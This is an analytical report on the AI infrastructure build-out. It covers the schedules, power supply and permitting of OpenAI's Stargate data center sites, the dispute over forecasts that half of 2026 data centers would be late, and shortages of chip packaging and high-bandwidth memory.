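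President Donald Trump announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture led by OpenAI, Oracle, Japan's SoftBank and the investment firm MGX, as Jackson reports in *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US* (2025). By that September the partners planned nearly 7 GW. Epoch AI's April survey, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), counted seven sites with more than 9 GW of facility power planned by 2029, close to New York City's peak demand. Only 0.3 GW was operating, all of it in Abilene. Epoch AI first published 0.6 GW, then halved it after Oracle wrote that 200 MW was running there. Oracle's figure was for IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 0.3 GW for the whole site.

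By September Oracle had delivered about 0.9 GW of facility power at Abilene, and Epoch AI estimates the full 1.2 GW for November. The total for 2029 is much less certain. About 8 GW still has to open, and in April Epoch AI expected five of the seven sites to finish in the last quarter of 2028. Much of that capacity depends on private power plants. Stargate's developers are building 6.8 GW of their own generation, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

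### Abilene, Texas

The 2025 plan was to complete Abilene in 2026, when it would need 1.2 GW, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. Crusoe, the developer, began putting up the first two buildings in September 2024 and announced a year later that they were operational. Cleanview has measured no faster project. But according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a dated log of the site, a satellite image from September 2025 shows one finished building and construction equipment still around the other, which Epoch AI thinks opened in December.

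| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement, satellite image |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | State filing, satellite images |
| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Estimate from images and Oracle's April post |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

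Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimated 1 November because Building 8 looked in March 2026 much as Building 3 had in September 2025, about seven months before Building 3's estimated opening. Building 4 probably opened in May, about two months after the late-March deadline in a state filing. If the last two buildings are delayed by as much, the campus will still be complete around the end of 2026.

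Abilene started quickly partly because it already had grid power. A 200 MW substation had stood there since 2022, two years before crews began clearing land for the data center. Epoch AI judges that it could supply the first two buildings after an expansion in 2024. Crusoe could therefore open them before the site's 1 GW substation was ready. The larger substation looked nearly complete in January 2026 and complete in July. Crusoe also installed ten gas turbines, so the campus never depended on a single source of power.

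OpenAI once planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW but decided to put the additional 0.9 GW elsewhere. Microsoft then took on the same amount next door and is building it, also with Crusoe, so OpenAI's change of plan is no evidence of a physical limit.

### Shackelford County, Texas

The developer Vantage is putting up ten buildings on 1,200 acres just across the county line. The plan calls for 1.4 GW of IT power, supplied by more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each, with no grid connection. Epoch AI estimates that the whole facility will need about 2 GW, which is high relative to its IT power because Texas summers are hot and the cooling system saves water but uses more electricity. The 2.3 GW of engines on order would then leave about 15% to spare on the hottest days. That is much less than the 40% that SemiAnalysis suggested for a 200 MW site, but a plant with 500 engines loses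 little capacity when a few fail.

Vantage promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, and in April satellite images showed crews roofing it. In September Holbrook and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would start operations "imminently". By early December no one had publicly confirmed a start, so it is safer to count the site as under construction. After a handover, Oracle would still have to install and test the chips. At Abilene, about three months passed between the first racks and the full operation of Building 1. Epoch AI expected Vantage to finish the whole campus at the end of 2028.

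Small engines suit this kind of schedule because Vantage can open one building with a few dozen engines running and add more as it finishes the others.

### The 250-ton threshold

Project Jupiter is about as large as Shackelford, with 1.3 GW of planned IT power in four buildings. It was also going to run on its own gas plants. On 17 November 2025 the applicant asked New Mexico's environment department to permit two of these plants, the East and West microgrids. West would have had about 1,677 MW of turbines, and East would have been larger.

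Regulators judge such a plant by its potential to emit, meaning the tons of each pollutant it would release in a year of running constantly at full power. A plant with simple gas turbines counts as a major source if its potential to emit any one pollutant is above 250 tons, and it then needs a federal review called Prevention of Significant Deterioration. The threshold is 100 tons for plants that also use their exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine. Thresholds are lower in areas that fail a federal air standard, down to 25 tons of nitrogen oxides in Dallas and Houston.

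A major source must use the best available control technology for every pollutant it emits in significant amounts, which for nitrogen oxides means more than 40 tons a year. The developer has to model the plant's effect on the surrounding air and usually supply a year of monitoring data. The public then gets at least 30 days to comment. The regulator must decide within a year of receiving a complete application, so monitoring and review together can take about two years. Holbrook and colleagues note that nobody publishes national data on how long the reviews take.

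A developer can avoid all this by accepting an enforceable cap on how much the plant runs, as Jupiter's applicant tried to do for both plants.

| Plant | Potential nitrogen oxides, tons a year | Requested cap | Margin below 250 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 521 | 248.90 | 1.10 |
| West | 388 | 249.97 | 0.03 |

West's margin of 0.03 tons equals about one hour of its average emissions under the cap, and East's equals about 39 hours. One week of unusually high emissions could have put either plant over the threshold. In December the department replied that it could not enforce limits so close to 250 tons, Knuhtsen and colleagues report. The applicant lowered both caps to 245 tons, leaving a margin of about a week's emissions, and the department declared the applications complete on 22 January 2026. If the project had not been divided in two, its combined cap of 490 tons would still have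 required the full review.

The department then received about 7,155 public comments. On 23 March it postponed its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing, partly because the applicant was about to change its plans. On 27 April the applicant withdrew both applications and proposed Bloom Energy fuel cells instead. The fuel cells would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, also well below the 100 tons at which a plant needs a separate federal operating permit.

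The turbines might have been late even with a permit. The West application left the mix of two turbine models open, "depending on availability for purchase", which suggests that the developer had not secured all its turbines when it applied.

### Eighteen miles of pipe

Fuel cells solved most of the pollution problem, but they still needed natural gas, and the site had none. Transwestern planned to supply it through the Green Chile pipeline, a 17.8-mile, 24-inch line that would cost about $60.2 million, according to a Federal Register notice (2026). OpenAI's contracts with Oracle for Jupiter and Shackelford are together worth more than $150 billion.

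The pipeline would carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day. At about 293 kilowatt-hours of heat per dekatherm, that is a steady 4.9 GW. If the fuel cells turn half of that energy into electricity, they can generate 2.44 GW, almost exactly the plant's planned 2.45 GW, so the campus would need all the gas the pipeline could deliver when running at full power.

A September 2025 contract required gas to flow by 15 August 2026. Transwestern applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on 29 January under a fast procedure for small projects. It could build if nobody protested by 13 April. Anyone could protest, including FERC's own staff, and a protest left unresolved for 30 days would send the project to a full review.

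On 20 March the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state trust land. FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) explains that the commission's staff protested on 13 April because Transwestern had not supplied a finding from the state's historic preservation office that the route would affect no historic sites. Several environmental groups also filed challenges. Transwestern had until 13 May to produce the finding.

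*BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review for NM data center* (Prokop, 2026) reports that Oracle and Transwestern asked FERC for more time, writing that "time is of the essence". Lawyers for the Sierra Club and the Center for Biological Diversity replied that FERC had no procedure for extending the deadline. The deadline passed without the document. Two days later FERC opened the full review and asked for an analysis of routes that avoid state land. Transwestern then swore in its filings that no workable route avoided it.

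The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which controls most of the route, had used emergency powers to cut its environmental review from a year to 14 days. In early May it approved the pipeline across 16 miles of public land, according to its announcement in the Grant County Beat, *BLM issues rights of way for Green Chile natural gas pipeline*. Less than two miles of the route fell outside that approval, and only part of that land belonged to the state.

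### Three dates for Project Jupiter

The project's public schedule originally called for operations in the last quarter of 2026. On 10 June Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. Eight days later Knuhtsen and colleagues projected first power in 2029, because FERC's records did not support Oracle's date. SemiAnalysis had a good record on this site by then, having warned clients in March that the power plant was neither permitted nor settled, and in May that the pipeline would be late.

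By September SemiAnalysis had moved its own date about two years earlier. Holbrook and colleagues expected first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028. Transwestern had filed a new target of 1 February 2027, and FERC was working unusually fast. Holbrook's group still doubted the February date, which required FERC to approve the pipeline within about two months. Of the 33 comparable projects they tracked, FERC had approved none before the public comment period closed.

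A pipeline in Louisiana gives a rough check on these estimates. Energy Transfer, which owns Transwestern, is building a considerably wider 13.2-mile line there and allows 19 months between the federal filing and the first gas. The same interval would bring gas to Jupiter at the end of August 2027, after Oracle's date but well before 2029, so the June estimate now looks too pessimistic.

In August the New Mexico Supreme Court halted Project Jupiter's air permit proceeding and an emergency authorization to use water from a new well for construction (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization on hold*). It lifted the stay unanimously on 17 September and rejected an environmental group's challenge (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

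The fuel cells emit little nitrogen oxide, but the plant's application allowed for 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about twice what Albuquerque emits (D'Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). In emails that became public in October, environment department staff noted that estimates of some pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling (Searchlight New Mexico, 2026, *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions*). Oracle then proposed a design that would cut permitted emissions by about 35%, including more than 3 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to its press release, *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%, Including Greenhouse Gases*. The change may help the plant meet the rules, but it gave the department a new design to check a few weeks before its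 deadline.

That deadline was 23 November, but it might slip, according to Heatmap News' *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026). At the end of October, neither the department nor the hearing officer would say officially whether the timetable could hold (Searchlight New Mexico, 2026, *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit*). The pipeline also faced a new dispute because the state's attorney general had called FERC's environmental review "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*). Meanwhile, construction crews were working on the data center's cooling equipment.

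It is too early to judge the June objection that the campus would have no power before 2029. If gas arrives in 2027, the verdict will be "held in part", because permits and the pipeline will have delayed the project past its original 2026 date, but by much less than SemiAnalysis expected in June. If gas came in April, Oracle could even meet its revised date for a first building. The delay would still cost someone money. At some of Oracle's Stargate sites, the customer signs separate contracts for the data center and the power, and may owe rent on a finished building that has no electricity.

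### Why Jupiter fell behind

| | Abilene | Shackelford | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power source | Grid and gas turbines | Gas engines, no grid | Fuel cells, no grid |
| Air permit | First buildings opened in 2025 | No delay reported | Turbine plan withdrawn, fuel cells undecided in October |
| Gas supply | Crusoe filed for its own pipeline | No delay reported | State refusal and full federal review |
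| Local opposition | No delay reported | No delay reported | Thousands of comments, court challenges |
| Equipment | Gas plant looked complete in March 2026 | One engine model, more than 500 units | Turbines not secured, then a switch to fuel cells |

Equipment explains little of the delay so far, because no generator could have run at Jupiter without gas. It may matter more once the gas arrives. The plant needs 2.45 GW of fuel cells, more than Bloom planned to make in a year. It may also need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, which release stored electricity very quickly, to cover sudden jumps in the computers' demand. The largest existing supercapacitor installation that Holbrook and colleagues cite has 58 MW.

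The federal pollution threshold is also a poor explanation by itself, because it applies in Texas too. Even with the good pollution controls that Holbrook and colleagues assume, 2 GW of engines running all year at Shackelford would emit about 1,900 tons, far more than Jupiter's turbines could have emitted. Jupiter's developer lost more than five months because it designed its applications to stay just below the threshold and then had to start again with different equipment.

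Local opposition clearly hurt Jupiter, but the Texas sites may have had some too. Epoch AI's April survey mentions opposition to Stargate sites in Michigan and Ohio but not in Texas. It also omits Jupiter's opponents, so it may have missed others. Opponents also need a decision they can influence. In New Mexico they could comment on the air permit, go to the state's highest court and challenge the pipeline at FERC. A Texas developer who builds a pipeline within the state answers mainly to one agency, the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas. Federal rules on water crossings still apply, and a landowner who refuses to sell can force a private pipeline to take another route.

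The gas supply therefore best explains the different outcomes at Jupiter and the Texas sites. If New Mexico had approved the turbines in April 2026 as first planned, they would have had no fuel that summer. If the pipeline had opened on time in August, the campus would have been waiting only for an air permit that was due in November. Abilene could open its first buildings on grid power, but Jupiter had no grid connection and depended on one planned pipeline.

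Three sites are too few to separate the effect of needing a new fuel supply from the sites' other differences. The two Texas campuses are neighbors under the same state rules, so they are not fully independent examples. Abilene also started more than a year before Jupiter applied for its permits, and Shackelford's success is still a forecast. The remaining Stargate sites will provide a better test. In Saline Township, Michigan, the local utility will supply all the power, but residents are fighting the project. If that campus opens on schedule in 2028, it will be stronger evidence that local opposition delays a data center mainly when the site also needs a new fuel supply.

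## The claim that half of 2026 data centers would be late

Project Jupiter was one of many American sites whose opening date slipped in 2026. By spring, news outlets were repeating the claim that half of the country's data centers due that year were late or canceled. The claim goes back to a worldwide forecast published on 24 February by Sightline Climate, which sells data on energy projects.

According to *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), Sightline was tracking 777 data centers larger than 50 MW that developers had announced since the start of 2024, totaling 190 GW. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due in 2026. About 5 GW of that was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress with ten months of the year left, less time than a data center usually takes to build. Wang expected 30% to 50% of the 16 GW to be unfinished at the end of the year.

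That forecast is milder than Sightline's own construction count implies, since 69% would be late if none of the 11 GW could be finished in time. Sightline must have assumed that some of these projects would be built unusually fast or were further along than it could see.

The forecast was also compatible with rapid growth. Of the 16 GW, 8 GW would still open if half slipped, and about 11 GW if 30% did. Sightline had counted nearly 6 GW of additions in 2025, a record, so even its worst case meant a third more new capacity than the year before. Wang told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat 2025.

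### From forecast to headline

On 1 April, Bloomberg used Sightline's data in an article about America's dependence on Chinese electrical parts. The article's figures covered only the United States, where about 12 GW of data center capacity was due in 2026 and a third of it was under construction. Semafor's *US data center buildout slows on supply hurdles* (2026) reported that nearly half of the year's projects were "expected to be delayed or canceled".

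The word "canceled" went beyond Sightline's forecast, which was about delays. The firm's whole database included only nine cancellations. But the word had some basis, because Wang had said that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*).

Within days, news outlets were reporting the forecast as something that had already happened. The Tom's Hardware headline *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* puts the delays in the past, although the article describes a projection. TechSpot presented Sightline's worldwide figures of 16 GW and 140 projects as US figures. It also wrote that only about half of recent projects were meeting their completion targets, whereas Sightline had found that about a quarter of the 2025 projects were late. In October, *Tech companies need more data centers* (2026),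 a syndicated article on the website of the Colorado television station KRDO, asked why nearly half of "all planned projects" were delayed or canceled, without limiting the claim to 2026.

In late July, Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported that Currence, an energy intelligence firm, expected 30% to 50% of the year's capacity to be late. Currence is Sightline Climate under a new name, which its founders announced in June (Zou and Taylor, in *The IPO boom is back, baby!*), so the report was not independent support for the forecast. The July figures are the same as February's, including the 777 projects and the 5 GW under construction. If they had been current, with five months of the year left, the share running late should have been well above half.

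Zou and Taylor also estimate in their letter that roughly half of announced American capacity will never be built. This estimate is easy to confuse with the first, but it covers every announced project, whatever its date, and few analysts on either side of the dispute would object to it.

### Sightline's evidence from 2025

The forecast rests mainly on what happened in 2025. Developers had planned to open 110 of the projects on Sightline's list that year, and 26% were late. Developers had moved the opening dates of another 10% without much notice.

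It is unclear whether the 26% is a share of projects or of capacity. Latitude Media and Axios apply it to the number of projects, which would make about 29 of them late, while Sightline's press release applies it to capacity. The two can differ a lot, since a single gigawatt campus has as much capacity as twenty 50 MW sites. The quiet date changes also make delays harder to verify later. If a developer replaces "2025" with "2026" on its website in time, the project won't look late unless someone saved the old page.

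Wang expected a higher rate of delays in 2026 because developers had planned the 2025 projects two or three years earlier, before the shortages of labor and equipment. That is reasonable, but one year of data is not enough to estimate how much the rate should rise, and the top of Sightline's range is nearly double the 2025 rate.

Late projects also add to the following year's total. The developer QTS, which unlike most developers publishes the status of its sites, has announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that, or 1.2 GW, was promised by the end of 2025 but was still under construction in early 2026. It will count as new capacity in the year it opens. If the same share of projects slipped by about a year every year, the industry would gain nearly as much from last year's late sites as it lost to this year's delays.

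### The SemiAnalysis reply

In a June study, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis disputed both of Sightline's numbers. They argued that the figure of 5 GW under construction was far too low, since their satellite images showed more than that at two cloud companies' own sites, without counting developers who build for tenants. They also argued that most of the 11 GW without visible progress had never been realistic for 2026. SemiAnalysis puts such projects in 2028 or later, or leaves them out. Over the previous six months, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for the large cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5% for leased ones.

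Their examples show that an announcement can be weak evidence of how much capacity will open. Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus that would open its first 300 MW in 2026, but SemiAnalysis found no later news and no sign of work in satellite images. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a possible 400 MW campus in Texas, with a first phase in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and a customer. Cloudburst, also in Texas, has broken ground, but it promised only 50 MW of its 1.2 GW for 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues say some public estimates list the full 1.2 GW for that year, 24 times what the company promised, but they do not show that Sightline made this mistake.

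The small revisions are weaker evidence than they look, because a forecaster who was wrong from the start could also have learned little in six months that changed its mind. SemiAnalysis dropped the 2029 date the same article gave for Project Jupiter within three months.

Both firms also gain if customers distrust free counts and pay for a better one. Sightline's clients include utilities such as Southern Company and NextEra, and under its new name it launched a product that scores how credible each data center project is. SemiAnalysis sells its own project database to investors and technology companies. SemiAnalysis calls the rival estimates "vibe-coded", meaning that someone had an AI tool assemble them without much checking. But both firms use AI to gather documents and say they check the results through human review or satellite images, so the label does little to show which firm's estimates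 are better.

Other counts support SemiAnalysis on how much was under construction. Wilkins's *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* gives Sightline's American figures for later years, including 6.3 GW under construction for 2027 and 4.5 GW with no firm date. With the roughly 4 GW for 2026, that makes about 15 GW, plus a little for the years after 2027. The property firm JLL counted 35 GW under construction in North America at the end of 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *JLL*. It also counted 9 GW of new capacity there in 2025, compared with Sightline's 6 GW for the whole world. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said with the company's third-quarter results for 2025 that it had added 3.8 GW in twelve months, which would leave little of Sightline's 6 GW for everyone else.

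Part of the gap probably arises because Sightline's list leaves out sites of 50 MW or less and anything announced before 2024. It can take more than four years to get from buying land to a finished data center, so many of the sites opening in 2026 may have been announced too early to be included. These older projects are also the most likely to be on time.

### What to count as planned

A third count appeared the day before the SemiAnalysis article. The investment bank Jefferies found that half of the American capacity planned for 2026 was under construction, according to WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026). The amounts behind that fraction are very different from those in the Bloomberg story, so it does not clearly confirm that story.

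| Count | Area | Planned for 2026 | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline, February | World | 16 GW | about 5 GW |
| Sightline, in Bloomberg, April | United States | about 12 GW | about 4 GW |
| Jefferies, June | United States | 24 GW | 12 GW |

Jefferies found 12 GW under construction in the United States, as much as Sightline had found planned. Some projects may have broken ground between April and June, but hardly enough to triple the capacity under construction. If all 12 GW opened in 2026, the country would get the full amount on Sightline's American list, but a reporter using the Jefferies count could still write that half of the planned capacity was missing.

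Jefferies also warned that its planned total counts some capacity more than once. Latitude Media reports that developers often announce several projects at once and see which gets power and permits first. A company that needs one site may therefore be listed as the future tenant of three.

The share of planned capacity that is late is a poor guide to whether customers go short. Suppose cloud companies in one region need 600 MW of new capacity in 2026. Six experienced builders each have a 100 MW site under construction with a tenant signed. A newcomer then announces a 600 MW campus for 2026 without a customer or a grid connection, bringing planned capacity to 1,200 MW. If the six sites open in 2026 and the campus does not, half of the planned capacity is late, but only one of the seven projects is, and the cloud companies have all the capacity they need.

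If nobody had announced the campus and one of the six sites were delayed because its transformer had not arrived, only 17% of the planned capacity would be late, but a customer would be short 100 MW.

Knuhtsen and colleagues separate the two kinds of project by checking for land, a source of power and approved permits. They consider a project past the riskiest stage once it has at least two of these, and preferably all three. They also check whether the developer has paid deposits on equipment that takes a long time to make. These checks require searching local records for every site, so they take more work than collecting press releases.

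The deposits help explain how builders kept going despite the shortage Bloomberg described. Delivery of a large transformer took 24 to 30 months before 2020 and now takes up to five years, according to the Sightline figures in Tom's Hardware, while an AI data center takes less than 18 months to build. A developer who orders a transformer when construction begins will have a finished building with no way to connect it to power. Large cloud companies therefore order well before they start building and pay in advance to hold a place in the factory's queue. Some buy from Chinese manufacturers, directly or through American brokers. American imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 in the first ten months of 2025.

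The shortage is still real, but most of the delay falls on newer and poorer developers, who join the queue late. This fits Sightline's finding that smaller and newer companies had the worst delays. Canceling their projects does little to help other developers, because those that never ordered transformers have none to give up.

### Two late sites

Nebius's campus in New Jersey and Core Scientific's in Denton, Texas, were under way but fell behind schedule. Both were due in 2025, and both companies had little experience building AI data centers.

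In New Jersey, the developer DataOne counted on factory-made parts to meet its four-month target for the first 50 MW. The shell went up very fast, but late deliveries from a few suppliers added two months, and the electrical and cooling equipment took far longer to install than the shell took to build. In September 2025 a DataOne executive announced that delivery was imminent. Satellite images from that month show only the first chillers going onto the roof, enough for 25 MW. That half of the first 50 MW was ready around October. On 15 December workers were still installing the chillers for the other half, so the site had about 25 MW running, although DataOne had promised 100 MW by the end of the year.

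Workers probably finished the full 50 MW in January or February 2026. That was six or seven months behind the four-month target, and four or five months behind a schedule DataOne had also given, which put 25 MW in July and 50 MW in September.

Core Scientific was preparing the Denton site for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. In late 2024, Core Scientific said it would begin delivering capacity at its CoreWeave sites by the middle of 2025. A few months later it agreed to enlarge Denton by 70 MW, reported trouble with permits, and promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025. It also had to redesign the site's infrastructure because of changes to NVIDIA's GB200 system. By summer it was blaming weather and construction problems. Knuhtsen and colleagues suspect that an exploded transformer added to the delay. Their satellite images from the end of October 2025 showed several buildings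 with no chillers, which made the year-end target impossible.

Equipment shortages explain only part of these delays. Late deliveries caused two months of the New Jersey delay, and slow installation caused most of the rest. At Denton, the permits, the redesign and the weather all contributed. Neither company reported waiting for a power plant or a grid connection, so these delays don't support the usual argument about electricity.

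### Capacity added in 2026

No full count for 2026 exists yet, but first-half figures point to another record. Dallas-Fort Worth gained more than 2 GW in those six months, and Austin and San Antonio together gained 1.7 GW, according to Steele (2026), in *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, a summary of JLL's midyear report. Combined, these gains equal more than 80% of the half-year average for all of North America in 2025, when JLL's full-year total was 9 GW. JLL also found 66 GW under construction across the continent, nearly double the figure at the end of 2025.

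The same report gives a much larger number, 25 GW of "absorption", which is easy to mistake for new capacity. That figure must include contracts for unfinished buildings, because the whole continent had only 39 GW installed at the end of 2025. JLL says tenants signing now are mostly contracting for delivery in 2028.

*North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026), from CBRE, another property firm, reports slower but still rapid growth. Supply in the eight main markets it covers rose by 33.7%, or about 2.7 GW, to 10.9 GW in the year to June. CBRE's total for Dallas-Fort Worth is only 1.4 GW, less than JLL says the area gained in six months, presumably because CBRE leaves out sites owned by cloud companies. Neither firm's totals can be compared directly with Sightline's, and growth rates are safer to compare than amounts.

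CBRE's report also contains the best support for Sightline. CBRE attributes a dip in construction at the end of 2025 to power-related delays and says that power constraints are still lengthening completion times. Capacity under construction in its eight markets recovered to a record 7.5 GW by mid-2026, but developers had already leased more than 80% of it, and vacancy was 1.4%. *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reports that tenants were still filling new data centers as soon as they opened in late November. Customers would probably have used more capacity if builders had finished it sooner, so 2026 was not like the invented example, in which every customer gets enough space.

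The counts support SemiAnalysis on the size of the build-out. The objection that delays would stop capacity from growing in 2026 gets the verdict "outpaced", but Sightline never made that objection. It forecast that between 4.8 and 8 GW of the 16 GW on its list would be late, which cannot be scored until the year ends. That forecast may well prove right, because the list contains so many early projects.

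Even then, the verdict would be "held" only for sites waiting for power, equipment or permits, not for a campus that never found a customer or a lender. Telling them apart would require checking each of the 140 projects. The total capacity opened in 2026 is not enough, because some of it was due in 2025 and some was never on Sightline's list.

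## Shortages of chip packaging and memory

From 2023 to early 2025, chipmakers could not meet all their orders because they were short of advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory in one unit. In 2025 and 2026 they were short of the memory itself. Data center builders found ways around slow grids and scarce turbines, but for packaging and memory they had to wait for factories to expand.

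### Joining a processor to its memory

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, whichever company designs them. TSMC prints circuits on silicon wafers 30 centimeters across and cuts each wafer into dies, the bare pieces of silicon that do the computing. A processor die needs data much faster than the wiring on an ordinary circuit board can deliver it. TSMC therefore sets the die and several stacks of memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with dense, short wiring, and mounts the interposer on a base that connects to the rest of the server. It calls this process chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, or CoWoS.

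TSMC makes the interposers on wafers too, so it measures packaging capacity in wafers per month. The largest interposers grew over a decade from about 830 square millimeters to more than three times that, according to TSMC's 2024 annual report. A wafer holds at most about 25 interposers of the larger size, so bigger AI chips use up packaging capacity faster.

Other companies such as ASE and Amkor offer similar packaging but were slow to expand. Shilov (2023) explains in *TSMC* that a mistake in ordinary packaging ruins one chip, but on an AI package it can ruin several dies and eight stacks of memory worth hundreds or thousands of dollars. The packaging firms were reluctant to take that risk because they earned little on each unit.

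### TSMC's forecasts and the capacity it built

TSMC gave the clearest forecast of the packaging shortage. In July 2023 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts that the company could make all the processor dies its AI customers wanted but could not package them all (*Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2023). He planned to double packaging capacity in 2024 and expected the shortage to ease toward the end of that year. In September 2023 the chairman, Mark Liu, said TSMC was meeting about 80% of customers' needs and that the shortage should ease in a year and a half, around March 2025.

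The table's 2023 forecasts of TSMC's capacity come from the Taiwanese outlet DigiTimes, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*. The later forecasts come from Chen and Shen's *TSMC to see CoWoS production capacity reach 60,000 wafers in 2025* and from the market research firm TrendForce. TSMC does not publish its capacity, so the third column gives analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI. The chip counts are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates.

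| End of year | Earlier forecast, wafers a month | Later estimate, wafers a month | NVIDIA AI chips shipped that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11,000 | 13,000–16,000 | 1.3 million |
| 2024 | about 20,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 3.8 million |
| 2025 | 60,000 (Chen and Shen), 80,000 (TrendForce) | 65,000–75,000 | 3.3 million by the end of September |
| 2026 | 70,000–80,000 (Chen and Shen), 100,000–120,000 (TrendForce) | 90,000–110,000 expected | |

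TSMC's forecast gets the verdict "held". NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon, which design most of the world's AI chips, were still using nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The shortage eased during 2025, so Wei's date was a few months early and Liu's was about right.

Anyone who treated the published capacity figures as a ceiling did much worse. If capacity had risen steadily from 11,000 to 20,000 wafers a month during 2024, it would have averaged 15,500, but later estimates imply an average of about 26,000. A constraint audit based on the 2023 forecast would have put NVIDIA's limit at about 2.3 million chips in 2024, assuming the same share of capacity and the same number of chips per wafer. NVIDIA shipped 3.8 million. The verdict on that ceiling is "outpaced", because the extra chips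 came through TSMC's own packaging lines. TSMC's own plans were also too low. In 2024, according to AnandTech, it planned to raise capacity by more than 60% a year, which would have a little more than quadrupled it between 2023 and the end of 2026. It is now on course for about seven times the 2023 level.

TSMC saved time by buying an existing building, as xAI had in Memphis. Chen and Shen link their 2025 forecast to a display panel factory that TSMC had just acquired. A new $2.9 billion packaging plant that TSMC announced in 2023 was not expected to open until 2027, according to Shilov.

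In a fast-growing industry, meeting only 80% of demand amounts to a short delay. Packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold during 2024, a rate that would close a 20% shortfall in less than three months if demand stood still. Demand was growing too, so the shortage lasted more than a year, but buyers were never more than a few months behind the output they wanted. The delay may have been even shorter, since customers who expect rationing often order more than they need.

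### High-bandwidth memory

The memory beside an AI processor is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its makers grind ordinary memory dies very thin, stack them and connect the layers with wires that run vertically through the silicon. A stack delivers data much faster than separate memory chips but is hard to make. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* attributes the limits on future supply mainly to stacking and connecting the dies.

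AI needs this speed because a language model has to read its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, each time it produces a token (a word or piece of a word). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters that take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs can read 576 terabytes a second, so it reads all the parameters in about 0.9 milliseconds. The arithmetic for a single user takes a tiny fraction of that time, and the processors sit idle for the rest. The rack can serve many users with each read, but with requests of ordinary length it needs about 870 users before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading.

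SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Epoch AI estimates that their combined HBM sales rose from about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Demand still exceeded supply, and in December 2025 a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. By May 2026 all three makers were effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the lithography machines that print the circuits.

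Even a fully funded factory takes years to open, because the builder has to put up a clean room, install the equipment and adjust hundreds of steps until most of the dies work. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021, and in July 2023 Liu moved the start of production to 2025 because too few local workers knew how to install the equipment. Memory makers expanding at home should be quicker, since the Arizona factory makes processors and was TSMC's first advanced plant in a place with little experience of the work. But even if they take only three years, a factory begun in response to the 2025 shortage will not open before 2028.

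### Who went short of memory

Several groups of buyers got less memory than they wanted or paid more for it. Chinese AI companies lost the most, because of American export controls. Samsung shipped them about 7 million HBM stacks, worth some $1.4 billion, in December 2024 alone, before new controls closed the Chinese market. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM by value went to buyers other than the four big American designers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, much of it probably to Chinese stockpiles. By the second half of 2025, the four were buying nearly all HBM.

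Makers of phones, cars and game consoles use ordinary memory rather than HBM, but they buy it from the same three companies. Epoch AI reports that AI demand drove up prices in all of these industries in 2025.

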